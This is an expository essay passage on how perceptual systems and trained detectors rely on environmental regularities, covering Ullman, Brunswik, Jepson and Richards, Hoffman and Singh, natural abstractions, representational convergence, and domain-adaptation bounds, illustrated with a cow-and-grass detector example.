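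Egan's example of a scene that breaks the rigidity rule is a mass of jelly moving through space. Egan expects a visual mechanism built around rigidity to give the wrong shape for it, but Ullman's mathematics implies that the mechanism should find no shape at all. The actual result depends on how much error the mechanism tolerates. No measurement is exact, so an exact test would reject rigid objects too. *The perceptual analysis of structure from motion for rotating objects* notes that models of this kind may fail after very small measurement errors, whereas people's performance declines gradually. A usable mechanism has to accept motion that is only approximately rigid, so it will also accept some moving jelly as rigid.

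Ullman's probability of zero also assumes that nobody has arranged the points. His own cylinder display violates this assumption. The viewer sees dots on a flat screen that keep changing their distances from one another, yet they pass the rigidity test perfectly because a computer calculated their positions from rigid cylinders. Films and videos of turning rigid objects pass it in the same way, so the probability of this coincidence is practically zero in a forest but not in a living room with a television.

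### Gibson and Brunswik on what light reveals

The psychologist James Gibson thought that theorists had made the inverse problem look harder than it is by starting from a single still image. As people move, the light reaching their eyes changes in lawful ways. His "ecological optics" started from the idea, stated in *The Psychology of Representation*, that light arrives from all directions at every possible point of observation. Gibson argued that some patterns in this changing light specify facts about the surroundings, and that the visual system picks them up without inference.

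An approaching object produces such a pattern. If it has width s and is at distance d, it fills an angle of about s/d in the visual field. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at the rate sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) / (sv/d²) = d/v,

which is the time left before it arrives. An animal could get this number from the light alone, without knowing the object's size, distance or speed. But the calculation is right only if the object keeps its size and its speed. A balloon that someone is inflating produces the same pattern without coming any closer.

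Gibson extended the idea to what he called affordances, such as being edible or good for cutting. Egan finds this extension unlikely for all but the simplest organisms. Edible things come in so many shapes and colours that the light they reflect probably has no common property, so an animal that sees something as food must be doing something like classifying it.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik expected most cues to be unreliable and wanted to know how unreliable. He defined a cue's ecological validity as its correlation with the target across a representative sample of the situations an organism meets. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) He used a separate term, utilisation, for how much the organism relies on the cue, which can differ from the cue's validity. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (1956), he observed that even the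 cues from having two eyes have limited validity for people who spend much of their time looking at flat pictures and through optical instruments.

Several weak cues can together support very good judgements. In Brunswik's survey of how well people judge the sizes of objects in everyday settings, the main retinal cue correlated 0.70 with true size, but people's judgements correlated 0.99. He attributed the difference to combining cues that can substitute for one another.

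### Measuring a cue in photographs

People tend to see things that are close together as belonging together. The Gestalt psychologists, whose school Wagemans, Elder and colleagues (2012) trace to a 1912 paper by Max Wertheimer, listed this "proximity" among their principles of perception, which they attributed to the physics of the brain. Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*, asked whether the principle also holds in the world, so that lines close together in an image are more likely to be the two sides of one object.

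They took seven stills from a well-known film, reproduced in a popular magazine, and picked out all 892 pairs of neighbouring lines that were straight and parallel to within about five degrees. They then measured the gap between the lines in each pair and classified what lay between them.

| What the two lines enclosed | Pairs | Typical gap (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| One whole object, such as a tree trunk | 334 | 1.2 mm |
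| Space between objects, such as a doorway | 171 | 2.8 mm |
| Ornament, such as stripes or lettering | 204 | 1.3 mm |
| Part of an object that another object overlapped | 56 | 1.7 mm |
| Lit area between a shadow and an object's edge | 33 | 2.8 mm |
| Shadow | 94 | 0.7 mm |

Closeness had a correlation of 0.34 with being one object when objects were compared only with the spaces between them. With everything included, the correlation fell to 0.12, mostly because of shadows, which are narrow and often run alongside an object's edge. For objects against shadows alone, the correlation was −0.22, so closeness was associated with shadows rather than objects. Brunswik noted that the film-makers had used strong artificial light, which may have made narrow shadows unusually common.

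Both positive correlations were statistically significant, which Brunswik took to mean that they would hold in other scenes. The test can't show this, because it treats the 892 pairs as independent when they came from seven pictures of one film. The result shows that closeness can carry information about objects, and that the amount depends on what else is in the picture, including how it was lit.

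If closeness is informative, people could have learned to use it, and Brunswik thought this made the Gestalt account less compelling. But he granted that a valid cue need not be learned. He also said that his explanation would be much weaker if closeness had the same effect on people or animals living where it carried no information.

In a later study reported by Brunswik, Seidner examined cues to distance in 30 photographs of scenes from one person's daily routine, and went back to measure the real distances of 20 randomly chosen points in each. Across 300 pairs of points, height in the picture had a correlation of 0.41 with distance when Seidner counted points in the sky as very far away, and 0.21 when Seidner left them out. The correlations for brightness were 0.39 and −0.06, so brightness indicated distance only because the sky is bright. A detector that relied on brightness would look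 reasonably good in outdoor tests but would be useless in a corridor. Researchers now call such work natural scene statistics.

### Does the visual system assume these facts?

Vision scientists commonly say that the visual system "assumes" that objects are rigid or that light comes from above. Some mean this fairly literally. Bayesian theorists such as Jakob Hohwy describe perception as drawing on unconscious prior beliefs. Others think the system merely works in a way that gives right answers when those conditions hold.

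Orlandi defends the second view, starting from the shaded discs. On a Bayesian account, the brain compares two hypotheses, bumps lit from above and hollows lit from below. But infinitely many scenes fit the picture, so something must already have narrowed them to these two. A prior about overhead light is too general to do that, and something must also determine which of the brain's many priors applies to this picture. Orlandi argues that only the incoming signal can do either, because in our world this pattern of light usually comes from bumps or hollows. Orlandi then asks why the signal couldn't also narrow the possibilities to one. On this view, the priors are biases in how the brain processes the signal and don't represent anything.

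The argument works well against theories that start from a ready-made list of hypotheses, but its last step is weaker. The picture fits bumps and hollows equally well, so nothing in the light alone favours bumps. People see bumps because of a fact about our world, and the brain must somehow be arranged to suit that fact. Experimenters have trained people to change which direction they treat as the source of light, so whatever embodies the bias is adjustable, though it need not be a belief.

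It may matter little whether we say that Marr and Poggio's network represents its uniqueness rule. The rule consists of inhibitory connections between cells. No cell is active exactly when a point has a unique position, so in one sense the network does not represent the rule. But anyone who knew the wiring could work out the rule from it, and Marr and Poggio themselves described the network as "an explicit representation" of their two rules. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour for this network. They would predict different behaviour for a system that could use the same information elsewhere, for example to reason about whether the goldfish bowl is an exception.

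A related dispute concerns what the states of such a system represent. Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986) that, on Marr's theory, this depends on the environment. Suppose thin shadows normally cause a certain state in a person's visual system, while in another world thin cracks normally cause a physically identical state. Burge held that the two states represent different things, even though nothing inside the two heads differs. Egan has replied that the core of a theory like Marr's is the mathematical function the system computes, which is the same in both worlds. She treats talk of shadows or cracks as a gloss that helps us see what the computation is good for.

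Peter Morton, in *Supervenience and Computational Explanation in Vision Theory* (1993), took the middle position that different environments can justify different theories of the same neural process, but within any one theory, a difference in content requires a difference in the brain. Oron Shagrir, in *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), stressed that Marr wanted to explain both what function the visual system computes and why that function suits its task. Ullman's theorem is mathematically true in any environment, but most things in the environment must be rigid for it to explain how people see shape.

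### Moving a detector to another world

A system moved to new surroundings keeps the same wiring, so it gives the same output for the same input, and whether that output is right depends on the new surroundings. These philosophers could all agree on this, but they would disagree about whether to call a wrong output a misrepresentation.

When a scene violates a constraint, whether anything reveals the violation depends on the constraint. In a world made largely of glass, Marr and Poggio's network would still settle into states that obey uniqueness and continuity, because it can settle into no others, so nothing in its output would show that these rules no longer suited the scene. In a world of jelly, Ullman's scheme would often find no rigid interpretation, and that failure would be a warning. In a world of screens, it would find a rigid interpretation but still be wrong about what was there.

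A visual system can also compare mechanisms that rely on different constraints. Egan notes that the brain appears to have separate mechanisms for computing depth from movement, from differences between the two eyes' images, and from shading, so when one mechanism's constraint fails, another may correct the result. When a film shows a solid object turning, the movement indicates depth, but the two eyes' images indicate a flat screen. The comparison helps only if the constraints don't fail together. In a 3D film, the two eyes' images also differ as a solid object's would, so the disagreement largely disappears.

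The other remedy is to learn new cues. Brunswik expected perception to be somewhat flexible because the validity of cues changes from one habitat to another, and he describes a 1936 experiment in which Fieandt taught people an artificial cue. A grey disc hung in a shadow whose edges the observers could not see, so it looked darker than it was. When Fieandt made the whole shadow visible, the disc looked lighter. He alternated between the two arrangements, pausing when only a small tip of the shadow showed. Over 80 trials with eight observers, the tip alone came to make the disc look lighter, though the effect faded soon after training ended. The observers could learn the cue only because each trial went on to reveal the full shadow, and a detector in use often gets no such feedback.

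### Does evolution favour true percepts?

Marr thought that natural constraints enable human vision to deliver "a true description of what is there", but he did not think this of simpler animals. On his account, a housefly computes a few quantities, such as how fast the image is expanding, and uses them to land and to chase mates. It probably has no conception of a surface and will sometimes chase a falling leaf. Marr also said that a frog detects small, moving black spots rather than flies, which is close to Neander's view.

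Hoffman and Singh (2012), in *Computational evolutionary perception*, deny that humans are an exception. They start from the premise that natural selection depends only on fitness, and that fitness depends on the animal and its state as well as on the world. A steak benefits a hungry tiger, but not a full one that is looking for a mate, and never a cow. They add that computing an objective description takes time and energy that an animal could use elsewhere. They conclude that selection does not, in general, favour true percepts.

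Hoffman and Singh's model consists of a set W of states of the world, each with some probability, a set X of percepts, and a perceptual strategy P that assigns a percept to every state. Strategies range from those whose percepts match the world and preserve all its structure to those whose percepts are grouped only by what they mean for fitness. The strategies compete in evolutionary games, where those that score higher leave more offspring. Hoffman and Singh report that strategies tuned to fitness routinely beat those tuned to truth.

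A small invented example shows how that can happen. Food comes with four equally common levels of salt. Levels 2 and 3 are worth 10 points, while levels 1 and 4 are worth nothing because too little and too much salt are equally bad. An animal can have only two percepts, and it must choose between two random pieces of food. If its percepts are "less salt" (levels 1 and 2) and "more salt" (levels 3 and 4), they preserve the true order of salt levels but don't help it choose, and it averages 5 points. If they are "good" (levels 2 and 3) and "bad" (levels 1 and 4), it gets 10 points unless both pieces are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 7.5.

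The second animal wins because two percepts can't distinguish four levels. With four percepts, an animal that saw the exact level could learn at which levels to eat and would also average 7.5. The argument therefore holds only if perception is limited or resource-intensive, which it surely is, and if the animal has only one use for what it perceives.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, dispute the second condition. A stick looks the same whether a person wants to use it as firewood or as a weapon. In the paper's evolutionary simulations, the difference between percepts tuned to usefulness and those tuned to truth disappeared as the number of independent goals grew.

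In the salt example, suppose the animal also needs salty food to preserve for the winter, for which levels 3 and 4 are worth 10 points and the others nothing. Level 1 is now good for neither purpose, level 2 only for eating, level 3 for both and level 4 only for preserving. To choose well for both purposes, the animal has to tell all four levels apart. A detector trained to give one yes-or-no answer is like the animal with a single goal, in that its training objective does not require it to separate inputs that call for the same answer.

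Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, argues that Hoffman's reasoning applies only to creatures that respond to one simple cue at a time. When usefulness depends on several pieces of information that arrive separately, the best way to work it out can be to establish the objective facts first and then combine them. Hoffman and Singh's tiger seems to illustrate this. Its eyes can register that a steak is there, but not whether the steak is worth eating, because that also depends on the tiger's hunger, which its stomach signals.

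Marr had hinted at the same answer in a remark that Hoffman and Singh quote, that the payoff of more objective vision "is more flexibility". But the replies establish less than Marr claimed. Having several goals can force an animal to perceive the distinctions that exist in the world, but a further argument is needed to show that its percepts must also preserve the order and spacing of what they distinguish. An animal that can tell four levels of salt apart, for example, might experience them as four unrelated flavours, with nothing to indicate that level 3 lies between levels 2 and 4.

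## A mathematical account of when a cue is a reliable sign

Ullman trusted rigid interpretations because points moving independently would almost never look like a rigid object. Theories of perception often rely on the same kind of reasoning, that the world is probably as it looks because the image would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Jepson, Richards and Knill show in *Modal Structure and Reliable Inference* that such arguments need a further premise, which is a fact about the world.

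Their main example is a ball on a desk. It isn't moving across your field of view, so you conclude that it is at rest. A ball heading straight towards you or straight away from you would also keep its image in one place (ignoring the change in its size). But those are only two directions out of infinitely many, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a moving ball to look still.

This argument shows that a moving ball rarely produces a still image. The observer needs to know something else, which is how often a still image comes from a moving ball. Bayes' rule connects the two:

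posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds,

or, written out,

P(rest | still) / P(moving | still) = [P(still | rest) / P(still | moving)] × [P(rest) / P(moving)].

The coincidence makes the likelihood ratio large, but the argument leaves out the prior odds, meaning how common rest is compared with movement.

### Gas molecules and balls on desks

Because nobody can measure a speed of exactly zero, an image counts as still here if its speed is below a small tolerance δ, and an object counts as at rest if its true speed is below δ. Suppose the object is a molecule in a container of gas. Its velocity has sideways, vertical and line-of-sight components. In Maxwell's distribution, the standard description of an idealised gas, each component follows a bell curve centred on zero.

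A molecule at rest will usually look still. A moving one looks still only if its sideways and vertical components are both close to zero, so that the pair falls inside a disc of radius δ. The chance of this is proportional to the disc's area, so the likelihood ratio grows as 1/δ². To be at rest, a molecule needs all three components close to zero, which puts its velocity inside a sphere of radius δ. That chance is proportional to the sphere's volume, so the prior odds shrink as δ³. Multiplying the two gives

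(1/δ²) × δ³ = δ.

The smaller the tolerance, the worse the odds that a molecule that looks still is at rest, even though zero is the most probable velocity in Maxwell's distribution. Measuring the image more finely doesn't help, because the image doesn't show the third component of velocity. If the observer used two eyes to measure that component to the same accuracy, the likelihood ratio would rise to 1/δ³, but this would only keep the odds from shrinking with the tolerance.

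Balls differ from molecules because friction and gravity bring them to a stop. A ball on a desk is at rest with some fixed probability π, however small δ is. Otherwise its velocity comes from a smooth distribution, like a molecule's. The prior odds are then about π/(1 − π), which don't shrink as δ does, and the likelihood ratio multiplies them by 1/δ². With the constants set to one, δ = 0.01 and balls at rest 30% of the time, the results for the two cases are as follows.

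| Object | Likelihood ratio | Prior odds of rest | Posterior odds of rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas molecule | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| Ball on a desk | 10,000 | 0.43 | about 4,300 |

The observer sees the same thing in both cases and measures it equally well, but should draw opposite conclusions.

### Modes and key features

Jepson and colleagues call a special configuration, such as being at rest, a mode if it occurs in the world with a probability above zero. Modes arise when physical processes act on very different scales. Vibrations and air currents barely move a resting ball, while a throw can give it any speed in a wide range, so the speeds of resting balls cluster near zero.

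A key feature is a cue that reliably indicates a mode. As δ shrinks to zero, the likelihood ratio must grow without limit, and the prior odds must stay above some fixed positive number. The observer doesn't need to know the exact prior odds or the shape of the smooth distribution.

Some modes have no key feature. For example, suppose some rings on a tilted surface are circular and the others are elliptical. A circle seen at an angle looks like an ellipse, so an observer who doesn't know the tilt can't tell from one elliptical image which kind of ring produced it.

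Vision researchers had long been interested in "non-accidental" properties, such as two lines being parallel, lying along one straight line or meeting at their ends. Lines rarely look like this by chance, so researchers took the pattern in an image as evidence of the same arrangement in the scene. Richards and Jepson (1992), in *What Makes a Good Feature?*, found the same gap in this reasoning. Suppose two sticks float at random positions in space, and in a picture their ends appear to meet, forming a V. The end of the second stick could be anywhere in a long, thin cylinder that runs along the line of sight through the end of the first. The sticks meet only if that end lies in a small sphere inside the cylinder, so the V is almost certainly an accident of viewpoint. In a world of building blocks, whose edges do meet at corners, the same V is good evidence of a corner.

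Richards and Jepson add that an observer should learn something new from a good feature. Random sticks are almost never parallel, so an observer who sees two non-parallel lines in a picture can correctly conclude that the sticks aren't parallel, but could have assumed that without looking.

Feldman (2004), in *Bayes and the Simplicity Principle in Perception*, shows that Bayesian reasoning does not support inferences from non-accidental properties under a neutral prior, if "neutral" means spreading probability evenly over all possible images. Feldman reports that researchers widely believed it did. Suppose ordinary pairs of lines look parallel by accident with probability ε. Seeing parallel lines then favours the hypothesis of a special, parallel arrangement by a factor of 1/ε. But the neutral prior makes the special arrangement only ε times as probable as the ordinary one, so the two factors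 cancel and the odds are even, whatever ε is. To explain why people see parallel lines as parallel, a theory has to give the special arrangement extra prior probability.

### The same cue on the floor and in the air

In a more elaborate example from Jepson and colleagues, a ball inside a box can fly, bounce, roll along the floor or lie still. Suppose the ball's image is motionless and appears where the ball could be on the floor. Being at rest there is a mode, so the posterior odds that the ball is at rest grow as 1/δ², and the observer can safely conclude that it is.

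If the ball appears against the back wall, too high to be on the floor, nothing could be holding it still. A ball thrown straight up almost stops at the top of its flight, but the smooth distribution of flying speeds already accounts for that. The prior odds of rest are of order δ³, as for a gas molecule, and the posterior odds are of order δ, so the observer should conclude that the ball is moving straight towards or away from them.

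An observer who kept separate statistics for position and speed would get this wrong. If balls are at rest 30% of the time, the observer would give a ball in mid-air a 30% chance of being at rest. To avoid this mistake, the observer needs to know which modes are possible in which places.

The analysis can also be inconclusive. If the ball's image moves smoothly across a region where the ball could be on the floor, the ball may be rolling or flying. The most probable single combination of position and velocity is a rolling one, because rolling is a mode. But flying may be more probable overall, because so many different flights would produce the same image. Jepson and colleagues suggest that someone trying to intercept the ball might use the most probable combination, while someone predicting whether it will hit the floor might prefer the more probable category.

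They also imagine a frog that responds to a dark blob only if it moves faster than a certain speed. This threshold works as long as blobs that look still usually are still. A more advanced animal could track which processes operate where, and look more closely at a motionless blob in mid-air. It should adapt quickly to a place where a familiar mode has appeared or disappeared, and more slowly to one with unfamiliar modes. A preliminary experiment by Feldman gave this some support, since people could learn a modal property in a new domain from a single example.

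### When the world loses a mode

Suppose someone installs the desk-ball detector in a spacecraft, where loose objects drift. The camera is as accurate as before, so objects at rest still look motionless and moving objects rarely do. But nothing brings the objects to rest, so the posterior odds fall from about 4,300 to about 0.01, and almost every object the detector reports as resting is moving.

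Formally, this is an extreme base-rate shift. A milder one would do little harm, since even if balls were at rest only 0.1% of the time, the odds would still be about 10 to 1. But grass was only 19 times as common in photographs with cows as in those without, so the grass detector became unreliable once cows were rare.

A developer who tested the camera or remeasured the detector's hit rate and false positive rate would find nothing wrong, but someone who knew that the cue depended on gravity and friction could have predicted the fault.

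### What the idealisation leaves out

Jepson and colleagues assume an extreme separation between scales, which they say frees them from discussing detection rates and acceptable false-alarm rates. But real modes have some width. Suppose the desk vibrates, so that the image velocities of resting balls spread evenly over a disc of radius 0.05. With the threshold at 0.01, only 4% of these balls look still, so the likelihood ratio is 0.04/0.0001, or 400, instead of 10,000. Lowering the threshold further would not raise the ratio, and the detector would miss even more resting balls. Raising the threshold to 0.05 would catch all the resting balls at the same ratio. The posterior odds can't get much above 170, which is still good. But if the vibrations were as fast as a typical throw, there would be no mode left to detect.

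The limit also leaves out how bad each outcome would be. If being hit by a ball were 20,000 times as bad as ducking, it would be worth ducking even at odds of 4,300 to 1 that the ball is at rest.

The prior odds are always relative to an assumed context, such as balls on desks, so an observer who is wrong about the context will be wrong about the odds. Richards and Jepson concluded that what makes a good feature depends as much on the observer's goals and cognitive capacities as on the regularities of the world.

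### Natural abstractions

Knowing which cues are reliable in a world doesn't tell us whether a trained network will use them rather than something like grass. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to hope it will. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural", in that they reflect how the physical world is organised. According to a summary hosted by the Topos Institute, the idea is that a short description of one part of the world often contains everything about it that matters far away. For a container of gas, one such description is its temperature, since the position of any one molecule makes almost no difference elsewhere. Under the hypothesis, many kinds of mind will also converge on roughly the same descriptions.

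Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical version. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Split the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
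- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine Λ.

Temperature satisfies both conditions, at least approximately. You can work it out from either region, and once you know it, the details of one region don't help you predict the other. The exact bias of a coin satisfies only mediation. Two batches of 1,000 flips are independent given the bias, but you can't work out the bias exactly from either batch.

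Suppose that two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, both parts reveal it, and Bob's latent must capture any information the parts share, so it reveals hers too. The condition is also necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice can be sure of recovering hers in both cases only if each part determines it. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the theorem.

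The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies about detectors. A network trained only to answer "cow" or "no cow" doesn't have to predict the rest of the photograph. If it checks for grass, it needs no variable that explains why a cow's head and legs appear together, so the theorem doesn't imply that it has the concept of a cow. Even two complete models of the training photographs are assumed to agree only about those photographs, and may differ about cows on a beach. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent.

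Commenters on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that cultures and academic fields use different abstractions. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge. Another commenter distinguished the claim that good abstractions are useful from the stronger claim that they are unique. Wentworth replied that people need not use every natural abstraction. Islanders near the equator, for example, may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people will not have intuitive notions of snow that are only slightly different.

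This is more plausible for some concepts than for others. As one commenter pointed out, our concept of a tree probably depends mostly on trees, whereas our concept of justice also depends on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. If so, a network might find our concept of a tree without help from people, but not our concept of justice.

### Do networks converge on the same representations?

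The best-known evidence that networks converge comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They gave 78 vision models the same pictures, found each picture's nearest neighbours in each model's internal space, and counted how many neighbours two models had in common. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

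Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggested that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. They also noted that different senses may capture different information, which would limit convergence. Touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

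Several papers in 2026 tested how much of this convergence is real. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two sources of false similarity. Some measures give high scores to unrelated representations that have many dimensions when the sample is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. They estimated both effects by shuffling which picture went with which caption, then corrected for them. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure that compares the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that different models place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

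Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. Huh and colleagues had looked for each item's ten nearest neighbours among only 1,024, so a picture of a car might count as close to another vehicle because nothing closer was available. With 15 million items, the average share of neighbours that vision and language models had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision model might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. The larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop, because agreement between two vision models or two language models fell far less. Agreement between vision and language models was stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

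Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions improved the match between vision and language models only up to about 100 to 250 words, and the match never became as close as that between two vision models. When they ranked recent language models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the match with vision models did not keep improving with rank, though the upward trend partly continued when they used measures closer to predicting text.

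In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) disputed the idea that only local neighbourhoods converge. They linked all the items in each model's space into a single network with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. After a correction like Gröger and colleagues', this large-scale structure also became more similar as models improved. But the trend weakened as they required the link lengths to match more strictly. The evidence so far favours convergence on which things are related, at least at the level of broad categories, over convergence on a single detailed map.

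Researchers disagree about what the shared structure represents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that it reflects the events behind the data, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the theory behind this claim assumes every sensor records those events one to one, without losing information. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the more basic objection that similarity between two networks' internal states is a correlation, so it runs into Fodor's disjunction problem and can't settle what either network's states represent.

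This matters for detectors because two networks can share a shortcut. For example, two networks trained on the same photographs of cows could agree on which pictures are most alike because both grouped them by how much grass they contained. Training the networks on separate collections would rule out agreement caused by quirks of one collection, but both could still group pictures by grass because people mostly photograph cows in fields.

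## What statistical theory guarantees and rules out

When two networks both rely on grass, we can't tell from their agreement whether grass will still go with cows on the beach. A developer who wants to know this in advance usually has labelled examples from the old environment and may also have unlabelled inputs from the new one, such as thousands of coastal photographs that nobody has searched for cows. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly what can be guaranteed from these two collections.

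### A bound on the error in a new environment

Suppose training picks a detector f from some fixed class of candidate rules. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that

error of f in the new environment ≤ error of f in the old environment + D + λ.

The developer can measure the first term on held-out examples. D measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to the candidate rules. Any two rules disagree on some share of the inputs, and D is the largest difference in that share between the two environments, across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old-environment error and new-environment error that any single candidate rule achieves.

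Take a class with just two rules. One is the grass rule, which is wrong about 5% of photographs in the training collection and 37.5% on the beach where half the photographs show cows. The other looks for a cow-like outline, and suppose it is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, with or without a cow and regardless of grass. Whenever the grass rule is wrong on the beach, either the outline rule is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree about 40% of beach photographs, so the grass rule's error there is at most 10% + 40%. In the training collection they disagree about only 14%, which makes D 26 percentage points. That 14% can't be more than their two training errors added together, 5% + 10%, because two rules that are both right agree. Putting the pieces together gives

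5% + 26% + (10% + 10%) = 51%.

The true error is 37.5%, so the bound holds, but a guarantee of 51% is no better than a coin toss. (With finite samples there is a further term, which shrinks as the collections grow.)

Ben-David and colleagues did not expect useful numbers from their own data either. They trained classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product, such as books, then tested them on reviews of clothing. They also trained a classifier to distinguish each product's reviews from the clothing reviews, and used it to estimate how different the two were. For both books and DVDs, this estimate alone was well above one half. Still, classifiers trained on products with higher estimates made more errors on clothing reviews.

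Unlabelled data isn't enough to measure λ. The 40% disagreement on the beach shows that at least one of the two rules is often wrong there, but not which one. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues had to argue that λ was small because a classifier that counts words of praise and complaint would probably work for any product. They remark that anyone with enough new labels to measure λ accurately wouldn't need the old classifier. In a setting modelled on their experiment, training on the new examples alone gives the best bound once about 3,130 of them are labelled, however many old ones are available.

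### Two worlds that look the same

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method can avoid these terms in general, even by studying the unlabelled inputs more closely. The proofs construct pairs of worlds in which the learner receives identical data but the correct answers are opposite.

For example, a hospital might train a disease detector on the level of a blood marker. All its patients with readings below 20 are healthy, all those with readings between 20 and 50 are ill, and nobody has a reading above 50. A second hospital then uses the detector on patients whose readings are all between 60 and 80. These patients could all be ill (world A), or they could all be healthy (world B) because a harmless gene variant common in the area raises the marker.

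The labelled readings from the first hospital and the unlabelled readings from the second are the same in both worlds, so any method will produce the same detector in both. If the detector flags a share q of the new patients, its error is 1 − q in world A and q in world B. These errors add up to 1, so in one of the worlds the detector is wrong about at least half the patients, however much data of either kind the method uses.

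Covariate shift holds in both worlds because each reading has one right answer, which is the same in both hospitals. In each world, a simple rule also classifies everyone correctly ("ill above 20" in A, "ill between 20 and 50" in B), so λ is small. Covariate shift and a small λ are therefore not enough together, and the missing condition is overlap between the two sets of readings.

Overlap and covariate shift are not enough either. Suppose the readings in both hospitals cover the same range, but the first hospital's machine gives only odd numbers and the second's only even ones. Rules of the form "ill between a and b" can barely tell the two sets apart, so D is close to zero. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no reading occurs in both hospitals. Yet the data don't rule out that every even reading means the opposite of the odd readings next to it. This example is artificial, but the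 same gap exists in ordinary problems. As *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* points out, when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input is unlikely to turn up in both collections, so covariate shift is compatible with almost any labels in the new collection.

A small D and a small λ together do guarantee success, by the earlier bound. Covariate shift can't stand in for either of them.

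The theorems also bear on a popular remedy, retraining with extra weight on the old examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose old readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the right answer is "yes" except between 70 and 90. The detector can only say "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 70, which gives wrong answers only above 90. Now suppose all the new readings are between 90 and 100. Reweighting moves the cut-off to 100. If the right answer in that range is still "yes", the reweighted detector is always right and the ordinary one always wrong, and the reverse holds if the answer has changed to "no".

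### Which way the causes run

The data can't settle the matter, but knowledge of what causes what might. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that a mechanism in nature usually doesn't depend on what goes into it. If so, P(effect | cause) should stay the same when the causes become more or less common. The implications for a detector depend on whether its cues are causes or effects of its target.

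In some problems the cues cause the target. For example, cells cut and rejoin the RNA they copy from DNA, and the DNA sequence affects where the cuts fall. The cutting machinery is probably much the same across species, though their DNA differs. If a detector that predicts cuts from DNA is applied to another species, the distribution of cues therefore changes but P(target | cues) should stay fixed, which is called covariate shift. The detector may still need retraining, because a simple rule that fits the common sequences of one species may fit those of another badly.

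More often the target causes the cues. A disease causes symptoms, and a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the marks on the page. Then P(cues | target) should stay fixed when the target becomes rarer, but P(target | cues) will change, and the detector's answers need correcting by Bayes' rule. The correction requires the new base rate, which a developer can sometimes work out without any labels. A detector with hit rate h and false positive rate a raises an alarm on a share q = hb + a(1 − b) of its inputs, so

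b = (q − a) / (h − a).

If the grass detector raises alarms on 5.9% of new photographs, cows must appear in 1% of them, so only about 16% of the alarms are right.

On the beach, the same calculation gives a wrong answer with no sign of error. Half of the photographs there show cows, but few show grass, so the detector raises alarms on 17.5% of them and the formula gives a base rate of 14%. It fails because cows and grass both depend on where the photographer was standing, and cows don't cause grass. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that cause and effect have no hidden common cause of this kind. They also state that their paper proves no theorems.

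Schölkopf and colleagues predict that extra unlabelled inputs may improve learning when the target causes the cues, but shouldn't when the cues cause the target, because the inputs then contain no information about P(target | cues). They found support for this in the results of three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings for language processing. These results are evidence that causal direction matters to learning, but they don't test whether a detector keeps working when conditions change.

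### Looking for stable cues

A developer with data from several environments can check which cues keep the same relation to the target in all of them, even without a causal diagram, which nobody can draw for the pixels in a photograph. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine photographs from two countries, with cows on green pasture 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The difference suggests that the pasture is not part of what makes something a cow. Developers routinely lose this information by shuffling all their data together before training.

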